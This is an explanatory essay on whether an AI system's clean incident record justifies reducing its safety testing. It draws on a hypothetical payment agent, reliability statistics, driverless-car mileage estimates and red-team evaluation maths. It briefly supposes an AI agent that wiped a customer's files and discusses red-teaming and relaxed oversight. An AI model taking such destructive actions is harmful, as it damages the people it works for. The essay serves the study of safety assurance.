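# Whether a clean incident record justifies reducing safety testing of AI systems

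## The argument from a clean record and its terms

Safety testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deliberately examining it for dangerous behaviour or capabilities, before or after release. It takes money, time and skilled people. When a system has run for a long time without a recorded serious incident, its developer, a customer or a regulator may propose testing it less, arguing that experience has shown it to be safe. Engineers have long made this argument about railway equipment, rockets and medical machines, sometimes soundly and sometimes with fatal results.

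An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by itself with software tools. Suppose one such agent pays invoices, edits customer records and replies to suppliers for companies. It has completed 1,000,000 tasks with no recorded serious incident. Its owner tolerates at most one serious incident per 10,000,000 tasks. A manager now proposes to test it less.

### Basic terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, such as when an AI agent pays a forged invoice and the money is lost. A *near miss* could have caused harm but did not, such as when the agent approves the forged invoice but the bank blocks the transfer. Sources differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, reserves "incident" for actual harm and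 classes near misses as "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both. An agent with forty blocked transfers and no losses therefore has a clean record under the OECD definition but forty incidents under Wei and Heim's. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, so a million tasks without a near miss would be much stronger evidence of safety than a million tasks without a loss.

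A *clean record* is a period of operation in which nobody recorded an incident of a stated severity, and it means little if the severity isn't stated. *Severity* is the size of the harm, in money, injuries or deaths. Suppose the agent's owner calls an incident serious if it injures anyone or costs more than $100,000. Perset and Aranda count deaths and serious harm to health or property as serious, leave the exact threshold to each jurisdiction, and point out that small incidents can add up to a serious one. For example, three thousand wrong payments of $50 come to $150,000, but an owner who looks at each payment separately will find none that is serious.

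*Exposure* is the amount of operation behind a record, in tasks, miles, hours or users. It has to be counted because software that nobody runs never fails, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation*. The *failure rate* is the expected number of incidents of a stated kind per unit of exposure. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratories that AI systems run, proposes such a rate, safety incidents per hour of operation, sorted by severity. The owner's limit of one incident per 10,000,000 tasks is also a failure rate. The agent's true failure rate is unknown, and the record is evidence about it.

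The unit of exposure has to fit the hazard. If 900,000 of the agent's tasks were lookups and only 100,000 moved money, its exposure to payment fraud is 100,000 tasks, a tenth of the total. The agent's mix of tasks, users and conditions is its *operational profile*, which Musa and Ackerman define as the inputs a program receives and their relative frequencies.

### What "testing less" can mean

People use "testing" loosely for activities that yield different information. In safety testing, an engineer might plant forged invoices in a copy of the payment system and watch what the agent does with them. In *inspection*, a regulator or auditor examines a system, its tests or its developer's practices; an auditor might read the engineer's results and ask whether the forgeries were too easy to spot. *Monitoring in use* follows the agent's live tasks and stops the ones that look wrong. *Towards Trustworthy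 Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other physical AI systems, calls for every monitored condition to have a threshold, a required response and a deadline for that response. Monitoring supplies much of the incident record, so an owner who cuts it along with testing loses the means of finding out later that the cut was a mistake.

People can relax their monitoring of an AI system without anyone formally proposing it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent. Experienced users shifted towards letting the agent act without approving each step, although they interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. If the office agent's users behaved the same way, a person approved each payment in the early months, and those approvals partly explain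 the clean record in that period.

The owner could test less often, say once a year instead of at every update, or less deeply, with 200 planted invoices instead of 5,000, or by checking only the final payment and not the steps that led to it. It could also drop some hazards from the list. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a project that re-enacted publicly reported agent incidents with current models, found that most harm outside the laboratory came from incidents without an attacker, whereas benchmarks built from attacks measure the risk that researchers demonstrate. An owner who keeps the tests with forged invoices and drops those for plain mistakes may therefore be keeping the less useful half. Finally, the owner could replace outside testers with its own staff. The testing would then be less independent, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* considers independence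 most important where developers choose the test scenarios or interpret ambiguous results.

Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to test less. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes how the rules for certifying the shuttle's main engines weakened. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. Because NASA kept replacing parts, it began applying the rule to components instead of whole engines. For one set of turbine blades, it then dropped the doubling and set the limit at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, even though a crack had already appeared at that running time. Eventually, only a fully fractured blade counted as a failure, and a crack did not. Feynman remarked that on this definition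 "no engine has yet failed", so the weaker test also produced a cleaner record.

### The argument in six premises

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. The proposal to test the agent less deserves the same treatment. Its closest relative in engineering is the "proven-in-use" argument, with which a manufacturer justifies a ready-made component by its service history. Set out in full, the manager's argument runs:

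1. Nobody recorded a serious incident.
2. If serious incidents had happened, somebody would have recorded them.
3. With that much exposure, a clean record would be unlikely if the system were too dangerous.
4. The future will resemble the past.
5. The harm that remains possible is tolerable in size.
6. The testing to be cut adds less than it costs.

Therefore the owner may cut the testing.

The argument depends on Premise 1, which looks like a plain fact. But as the turbine blades show, the premise can be true only because the definition of failure has changed, so that events once counted as failures no longer are.

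If premise 2 is false, a clean record is compatible with any number of unnoticed or unreported incidents. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) require that engineers be able to observe every failure, and that they record every failure, all times of use and all times out of service. These requirements would be hard to meet for the office agent. If a payment goes astray, the supplier may complain to the customer, who pays again and never tells the agent's owner. Wei and Heim expect information about AI incidents to be scattered among many parties in this way.

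Premise 3 is the statistical premise, and it is doubtful even in the example. An agent exactly at the owner's limit would cause an average of 0.1 serious incidents in 1,000,000 tasks. An agent ten times worse would cause an average of one, but if incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, it would still have about a 37% chance of completing a million tasks without any. The clean record therefore does little to distinguish an acceptable agent from one that is ten times too dangerous.

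Inferring reliability from a record without failures is a respectable method. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that safety-critical software must typically handle a predetermined number of random demands without failure. But people underestimate how long the record must be. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate, on rough assumptions, that the machine had run for about 50,000 hours without failure before the first incident. The international standard they apply would have required 300,000 such hours for its lowest grade of safety integrity.

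Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assessors who take the independence of tests for granted can be extremely optimistic, because software can be very likely to pass extensive testing without a failure even when its true probability of failure is undesirably large. A clean record on a million nearly identical invoices could mislead assessors in this way.

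Premise 4 can fail because the system changes or because its surroundings do. One of the Therac-25's faults was in the software from the start, but it appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to become that fast. With Ariane 5, the surroundings changed all at once. Its engineers reused a guidance component and its software from the older Ariane 4 rocket and reduced the testing and validation on a proven-in-use argument. On the first flight, in June 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed both the main and the back-up computer. Schäbe and Braband assume, for the sake of argument, that the component worked without error on all 116 missions Ariane 4 ever flew, and conclude that the change of environment would still have invalidated the argument. They add that a repaired component usually has to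 count as a different component, which makes the argument hard to apply to software that its developer keeps improving.

Premise 5 concerns the severity of failures. A clean record provides almost no information about this because it contains no serious failures to measure. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. One serious incident per 10,000,000 tasks may be a sensible limit for an agent that can lose $200,000 at a time. If the same agent is given authority over a company's whole treasury, that limit is far too loose, even though the agent's record is the same.

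Even if everything so far holds, the owner might still be wrong to cut testing if premise 6 is false. Testing may find faults that operation has not yet triggered. It may also be why the record is clean. NASA defended its cracked turbine blades on the grounds that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them and replace the blades before a fracture. If that was right, as Feynman accepted it might be, the inspections were preventing fractures, so the absence of fractures was not a reason to stop inspecting.

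The strength of evidence needed for each premise depends on how large the cut in testing is and how easily it can be reversed. Moving one routine test from monthly to quarterly, with the option of moving it back, can be justified by much weaker evidence than disbanding the test team.

### The case for testing less

Saving money is not the only argument for the manager's proposal. Operation provides evidence from real use, which no test reproduces completely. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* quotes Willoughby, who defended NASA's turn away from statistical test programmes, as saying that testing gives "only a snapshot under particular conditions". *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise says that deployment records have a realism that controlled tests lack, and Wei and Heim observe that audits before release may miss problems that emerge afterwards. A million office tasks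 will include misspelt names, duplicate invoices and angry suppliers in combinations that no tester would have thought of.

Testing also becomes more expensive as the target failure rate falls. Musa and Ackerman show that its cost rises more than proportionally, while the cost of failures after delivery shrinks. At some point the total cost is lowest, and further testing costs more than the failures it prevents. They also show that testers can calculate when to stop. In their worked example, after 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time, the tester could be 95% certain of reaching the target failure rate within roughly another 10 hours.

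Testing an agent with a clean record also takes testers' time away from other systems. Musa and Ackerman advise giving more test time to components with higher initial failure rates. Suppose the owner has a second, newer agent that has completed 5,000 tasks and has access to the same bank accounts. While testers are planting another forged invoice for the old agent, they can't examine the new one. An owner who refuses to reduce testing whatever the evidence will probably test the more dangerous system too little.

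This is a good argument for moving testing effort from the old agent to the new one, but a weaker argument that the old agent is safe enough. The move is justified if the next hour of testing is likely to find more in the new agent, and the difference in exposure gives some reason to expect that. Whether the old agent meets the owner's own safety standard doesn't depend on how it compares with the new one, and a million tasks are not enough to show that it does. Musa and Ackerman based their stopping point on 98 failures that testers had found at a falling rate, whereas a clean record contains no failures from which to measure a trend. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a system may have no harm on record because people used it little or cautiously, or because they were lucky, and not because its risk is acceptable. Cautious use is quite likely for an office agent, since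 few companies would start by giving it their largest invoices.

### Whose record

The record discussed so far belongs to one agent. Its developer may sell four others, one of which wiped a customer's files last spring. The developer then has an incident on its record even though the office agent has none, and if all five share a language model, the lost files are a warning about the office agent too. Conversely, when a developer with no known incidents releases a new agent, customers trust it before it has had time to earn that trust. A clean record may also cover only one kind of harm. A million tasks without a fraudulent payment don't show whether the agent discloses one customer's data to another, so the payment record doesn't justify cutting the privacy tests.

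Outsiders have little evidence for comparing developers, even after researchers catalogued agent incidents in 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public disclosures, states that it does not support ranking vendors or scoring deployment risk, because the disclosures lack exposure figures. A vendor with no entries may be careful or may have very few customers. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* adds that few incident reports name the model and its version, and that public reports probably over-represent the incidents people choose to write about.

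The widest record covers the whole industry, and it matters when governments decide how tightly to restrict AI development in general. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the conditions under which states might relax a treaty limit on the computing power used to train AI systems. In his view, a good condition reflects the true level of risk even when companies with money at stake work to satisfy it regardless of its purpose. He also expects more accurate conditions to be harder to verify. "No serious incident on record" would be easy to verify, but it measures risk poorly, and the companies with the most to gain from it would help keep the record.

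## What zero observed failures can establish

Premise 3 of the manager's argument is that an agent that was too dangerous would probably not have completed a million tasks without a serious incident. A short calculation can check this, assuming that people would have noticed and recorded any serious incident, that every task carries the same risk, and that the outcome of one task does not affect the next.

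### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a task ends in a serious incident. A single task then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n tasks in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is

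p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were then claiming zero mortality for their new endoscopic operations. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 3%, but cannot rule out a rate of 2%.

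For the office agent, n is 1,000,000, so the bound is 3 serious incidents per million tasks. The owner tolerates one per 10,000,000, which is thirty times lower. To bring the bound down to that limit, the agent would need about 30,000,000 tasks without a serious incident. Even at 50% confidence, it would need about 7,000,000. The million tasks it has completed give only about 10% confidence that it meets the limit.

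The bound is an upper limit, but it is easy to misread as an estimate. The agent's true rate may be one in a billion, with a record too short to show it. This agent's bound is 3 per million, while the newer agent, which has completed 5,000 tasks without a serious incident, has a bound of 600 per million. Read as estimates, these figures would make the newer agent 200 times as dangerous, although the only known difference is the number of tasks completed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends also using what was known beforehand. Adding bounds is misleading too, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism compounds. If the owner tracks ten kinds of serious incident and none has happened, the ten separate bounds add up to 30 per million,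 whereas a single bound on all ten kinds together is still 3 per million.

The formula also shows how often agents of different quality would earn a clean record:

| True rate of serious incidents | Clean after 1 million tasks | Clean after 10 million | Clean after 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the owner's limit | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| At the limit (1 per 10,000,000) | 90% | 37% | 5% |
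| 3 times the limit | 74% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10 times the limit | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 30 times the limit | 5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

After a million tasks, an agent exactly at the limit is only about two and a half times as likely to have a clean record as one at ten times the limit. By itself, then, a clean record is weak evidence in the agent's favour, though an owner who already had good reasons to trust the agent may find it useful.

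The last column shows that an owner who waits for statistical proof will keep testing many agents that are already safe enough. An agent exactly at the limit, and therefore acceptable, would complete 30 million tasks without a serious incident only 5% of the time, and one twice as safe as required would do so only 22% of the time. A single serious incident in the run would raise the number of tasks required from 30 million to about 47 million.

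### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same formula to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when the report came out, though driverless taxis have since driven far more.

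A clean record becomes informative much sooner for harms that happen more often. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles as the benchmark, the same fleet would need 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months of driving. For reported crashes, it would need a month. The same applies to the office agent. If it made a small error once in 10,000 tasks, a million tasks should have produced about a hundred errors, so a record without any would be excellent evidence that the rate is lower. The million tasks are poor evidence only about the rare, expensive incidents, which worry the owner most.

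The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that the cars kill nobody. Real fleets will have fatal crashes, so a developer must estimate their rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, would take about 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, showing this would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100.

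The blog Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock count deaths when they should count fatal crashes, since a crash that kills three people is one failure of the car. It calculates 291 million miles instead of their 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two manufacturers for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula, and the worked examples that require billions of miles involve about 40 to 100 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be a fair approximation. Kalra and Paddock themselves acknowledge a larger uncertainty, which is that they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Allowing for that uncertainty would increase the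 required mileage.

### Why operation alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation faced this problem much earlier. Regulators commonly required that an airliner's critical equipment have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software met such a requirement.

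They imagined an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of complete ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of perfect operation, the program therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. The assessor would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years, before the program had an even chance of completing another billion. By the same formula, after a million clean tasks, the office agent has an even chance of completing the next million without a serious incident and a 1 in 11 chance of completing the next ten million.

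An assessor with prior knowledge of the program can be more confident than the test alone would justify, but most of the confidence then comes from that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the testers can run it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe that the program meets the requirement before the test begins.

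Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't close the gap either. Musa and Ackerman's stopping rule works for moderate targets, but Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns when they followed the testing of a command-and-control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones are harder to find because they cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

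A developer might point instead to its earlier products. Suppose its last five agents all met their safety targets. For an assessor with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success after n successes and no failures at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The sixth agent would then have a 6 in 7 chance of meeting its target, and a 1 in 7 chance of missing it is high for a system that can empty a bank account. Even this estimate assumes that the sixth agent is similar to the other five, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software.

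In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the limit on how reliable software can be proved to be depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for, and that it moves as computers get cheaper. They reject other writers' reading of the earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The owner of the office agent might well be able to run 30 million simulated invoices. But they observe that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation and the program that marks the results are trustworthy. If the marking program accepts a well-forged invoice as genuine, 30 million clean simulations will not reveal that the agent pays such invoices.

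### How much a clean test result is worth

AI laboratories also produce clean records by testing. A laboratory might put several hundred harmful requests to a language model, see no harmful answer and report the result as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong such evidence is. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and its only author, Bandana Kaur, works at the company APIsec Research Labs.

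Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, it gives harmful answers at an elevated rate, p_u. Under the other, it does so at an acceptable rate, p_s, which in most of the examples is half as high. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the probability of that result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the probability of observing zero failures if the model is at the elevated rate, divided by the probability of observing zero failures if it is not. If the ratio is 1, the result is equally likely either way and doesn't change the odds that the model is at the elevated rate. If the ratio is 0.1, those odds fall to a tenth.

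Finding no failures on a test can be good evidence against a fairly common harm but almost worthless as evidence against one ten times rarer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time should produce about five harmful answers on it, and has only about a 0.5% chance of producing none. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of producing none is 59%. If the elevated rate is 1%, a result of zero harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which lowers the odds of elevated risk about fourteenfold. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the odds fall by less than a quarter.

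The formula also gives the number of prompts that a laboratory needs. If r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one, a likelihood ratio of τ or lower takes roughly

n ≥ −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)]

To lower the odds that a model has the elevated failure rate tenfold, a laboratory needs 458 prompts without a failure when that rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. The reduction needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require a hundredfold reduction, which takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

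Any fixed budget therefore limits how far a single result can shift the odds. Kaur calls this limit the *evidential ceiling*. With at most 100,000 prompts, a result with no failures can't halve the odds once the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises laboratories to stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The largest of the eight published test sets in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items. The audit used only the size of each set and assumed the harm rates, so it shows which sets are too small for which harms, but not how any particular model behaves.

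For the office agent, we can take the acceptable failure rate to be the owner's limit and the elevated rate to be ten times that. A million tasks without a failure then give a likelihood ratio of 0.41, which reduces the odds that the agent has the elevated rate by a factor of two and a half, as before. Reducing the odds tenfold would take about 2.6 million tasks without a failure. This is far fewer than 30 million because it only separates an agent at the limit from one at ten times the limit. Separating it equally well from an agent at twice the limit would take about 23 million.

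Kaur also asks how a clean sheet compares with a single harmful answer. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, one harmful answer in 520 prompts raises the odds of elevated risk by about half, which outweighs the reduction from a clean sheet. For rarer harms the gap is enormous. At 0.001%, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds, while a clean sheet lowers them by about a quarter of one per cent. The two results carry equal weight at a rate of about

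ln(1/r) / [2n × (1 − r)]

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above that rate the clean sheet is the stronger evidence, and Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them worthless. The defence is weaker than it sounds. At an elevated rate of 1%, a single harmful answer in 520 prompts is itself reassuring, because a model at that rate should have produced five. The clean sheet "outweighs" the failure there only in the sense that no harmful answers are better news than one. Kaur acknowledges the reversal, which begins at twice the crossing rate.

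A million tasks without a serious incident lowered the odds that the office agent is ten times too dangerous by a factor of 2.5, but one serious incident in those tasks would have raised the odds about fourfold. An owner willing to cut testing after a million tasks without an incident should be even more willing to increase it after a single incident.

A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can achieve what a larger test can't. Suppose that a skilled attacker can provoke harm from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds of danger fall ninefold, a result that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the attacker also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory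 reports how often its attacks succeed against a model that it knows to be dangerous. The difference still matters for the manager's proposal, because the office agent's million tasks were ordinary work that nobody designed to expose a dangerous agent. If the owner drops well-designed attacks because ordinary work has gone smoothly, it may be giving up stronger evidence than those tasks provide.

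### Tasks that succeed or fail together

So far every task has counted as a separate trial, but many of the agent's tasks resemble one another. If it handles one invoice from a supplier correctly, it will probably handle the next 24 from the same supplier correctly, so those 24 add little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, which Kaur applies to AI tests:

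1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for trials that always share the same outcome. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the office agent's tasks come in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A million tasks are then equivalent to about 294,000 independent ones, and the upper confidence bound rises from 3 per million to about 10. If all 25 tasks in a group always succeed or fail together, the million tasks are equivalent to 40,000 and the bound is 75 per million. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size in the formula for independent trials gives only a rough approximation, although the direction of the correction is certain.

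Published results rarely let outsiders estimate how often a model fails. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response from its Claude 2 model that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial, Kaur estimates with 95% confidence that the true rate is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

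Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons. A program may receive a run of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault. One failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. The program's surroundings may become steadily more demanding, as when an aircraft flies into worsening turbulence. The office agent might work perfectly for months and then pay forty forged invoices in one afternoon because a fraudster has found a format that it accepts.

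The results show that assuming failures are independent sometimes still gives a conservative claim. But in some situations, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A plausible explanation is that a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in streaks, whereas a clean record could also come from an agent that fails rarely but then many times in a row.

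### Risks that differ or change

If the tasks are independent, the 3/n bound holds even when the failure rate isn't constant, but it applies to the average risk of the tasks that the agent actually did. This is because a clean record is never more likely when risk varies between tasks than when every task carries the average risk. The bound doesn't hold for each kind of task. If only 100,000 of the million tasks moved money, the bound for those is 3 per 100,000, ten times the overall bound.

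The average also becomes misleading when the mix of tasks changes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to allow for this. In its example, a car's camera system may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, and engineers have tested it on images from German roads. They estimate that 0.05% of its use will fall outside those conditions, for instance after the car crosses into France. Because nobody has tested the system there, they assume it would miss every sign, so they lower the limit for the German tests to about 0.15%.

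This allowance would be severe for the office agent. Suppose that one task in a million is of a kind the agent has never handled. If the owner assumes that every such task causes a serious incident, those tasks alone contribute one serious incident per million tasks, which is ten times the limit. A clean record on familiar tasks cannot lower that rate. The assumption is surely too harsh for most unfamiliar invoices, but the owner would need other evidence, such as a test with unfamiliar invoices, to justify a milder one.

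### The dispute over simplistic assumptions

In December 2025, engineers on the System Safety mailing list argued about whether these calculations are useful, given their many doubtful assumptions. The discussion, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, followed Peter Ladkin's posting of a link to Kalra and Paddock's work. Phil Koopman called the work dated. He wrote that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience, and that the human benchmark is so hard to establish that companies can pick a flattering one. Derek Jones accused Kalra and Paddock of making "simplistic assumptions" and apparently choosing numbers to fit their conclusion. Ladkin thought neither the question nor the answer was dated.

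Lorenzo Strigini, co-author of the 1993 paper, conceded that the assumption of an unchanging car in an unchanging environment is normally wrong. He defended the calculation as a check on the best possible case, in which every mile driven is relevant. A safety claim that fails even in that case is clearly too optimistic. He still sees people claim great safety on far too little evidence.

This is a good defence of using the calculation to reject claims, but it gives much less support for using it to accept them. The office agent's million tasks fall short of the 30 million needed even if all of them are independent and nothing ever changes, so criticising those assumptions can't help the manager. If the agent had completed 30 million tasks with no observed failures, it would have passed only the best-case check, and Koopman's objections would still need answers.

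Jones then asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. His arithmetic is right, and at that rate the fleet would cover 275 million miles in under six months. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it on the roads in large numbers, which is a different question from judging a car already in mass use. Aviation regulators can see afterwards that most types of airliner had few accidents, but when they certify a new type they have to decide whether it will be one of the exceptions.

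The difference matters for AI agents, because a developer can put thousands of copies to work within days. Those copies may complete thirty million tasks very quickly, but customers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Fast growth also doesn't help if the agent keeps changing. Les Chambers argued in the same thread that changing a single line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. Strigini took a more moderate position. He and his colleagues have tried to calculate how much evidence a record still provides after a change, and they found that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence the assessor could justify beforehand.

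## Bayesian estimates that use what was known beforehand

The owner of the office agent knows more about it than how many tasks it has completed. Before release, engineers planted forged invoices, read the code that connects the agent to the bank and tried to trick it into making dangerous payments. The rule of three doesn't use what they learned, but Bayesian inference combines it with the operating record.

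### Updating a prior on a clean record

A *prior* is the probability an assessor gives to each possible failure rate before seeing the operating record. The *posterior* is the probability the assessor should give to each rate afterwards. To calculate it, the assessor multiplies each rate's prior probability by the chance that an agent with that rate would have produced the record, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

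Suppose the assessor considers only two rates possible. With 90% probability the agent is exactly at the owner's limit of one serious incident per 10,000,000 tasks, and with 10% probability it is ten times worse. By the formula behind the rule of three, the chance of a clean million tasks is 90.5% at the limit and 36.8% at the worse rate. Multiplying each chance by its prior probability gives 0.814 and 0.037, so the posterior probability that the agent is at the limit is 0.814 out of 0.851, or about 96%. An assessor who started at 50% would end at 71% on the same record.

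In reality the rate could be anything between 0 and 1, so a complete prior is a curve over all those values. Assessors with no firm opinion often take a ready-made curve. The *uniform prior* treats every rate as equally likely. The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. Some regulatory guidance suggests such priors, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, compare their results for driverless cars with Kalra and Paddock's. After n tasks without a failure, the average failure rate under the posterior is

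1/(n + 2) with the uniform prior

0.5/(n + 1) with the Jeffreys prior

For the office agent, the estimated rate is about 1 serious incident per million tasks with the uniform prior and 0.5 with the Jeffreys prior. The probability that the agent meets the owner's limit is about 10% with the uniform prior and 35% with the Jeffreys prior. Both calculations use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

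The choice of prior would hardly matter if the agent had made 100 small errors in its million tasks, because the two priors would give error rates of 101 and 100.5 per million. But a record with no errors cannot correct a badly chosen prior. Both priors belong to a family defined by a number, a, with smaller values putting more weight on rates near zero. After a long clean record, the posterior average is about a/n. The uniform prior has a = 1 and the Jeffreys prior has a = 0.5. An owner who chose a = 0.1 would get an estimate equal to its own limit, and could then announce that the agent meets it.

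Neither of the standard priors is a neutral starting point. Both imply such poor safety that no one who believed either would have given a new agent access to a bank account. An assessor who held the uniform prior would expect the agent to cause a serious incident in half of its tasks, and would give it a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of meeting the limit. Under the Jeffreys prior, that chance is about 1 in 5,000.

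Experts asked for their beliefs about a system's failure rate are poorly placed to give a complete prior distribution. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well only where they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products in a career and rarely learns the true failure rate of the reliable ones. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that experts required to give a complete distribution will fill the gaps with unsupported assumptions. When there are few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the conclusion.

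### Conservative Bayesian inference

An expert who can't specify a full prior distribution may still be able to justify one claim about it, such as 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, so for the office agent it is a task. *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts from such a claim, considers every prior consistent with it, and calculates with the least favourable one.

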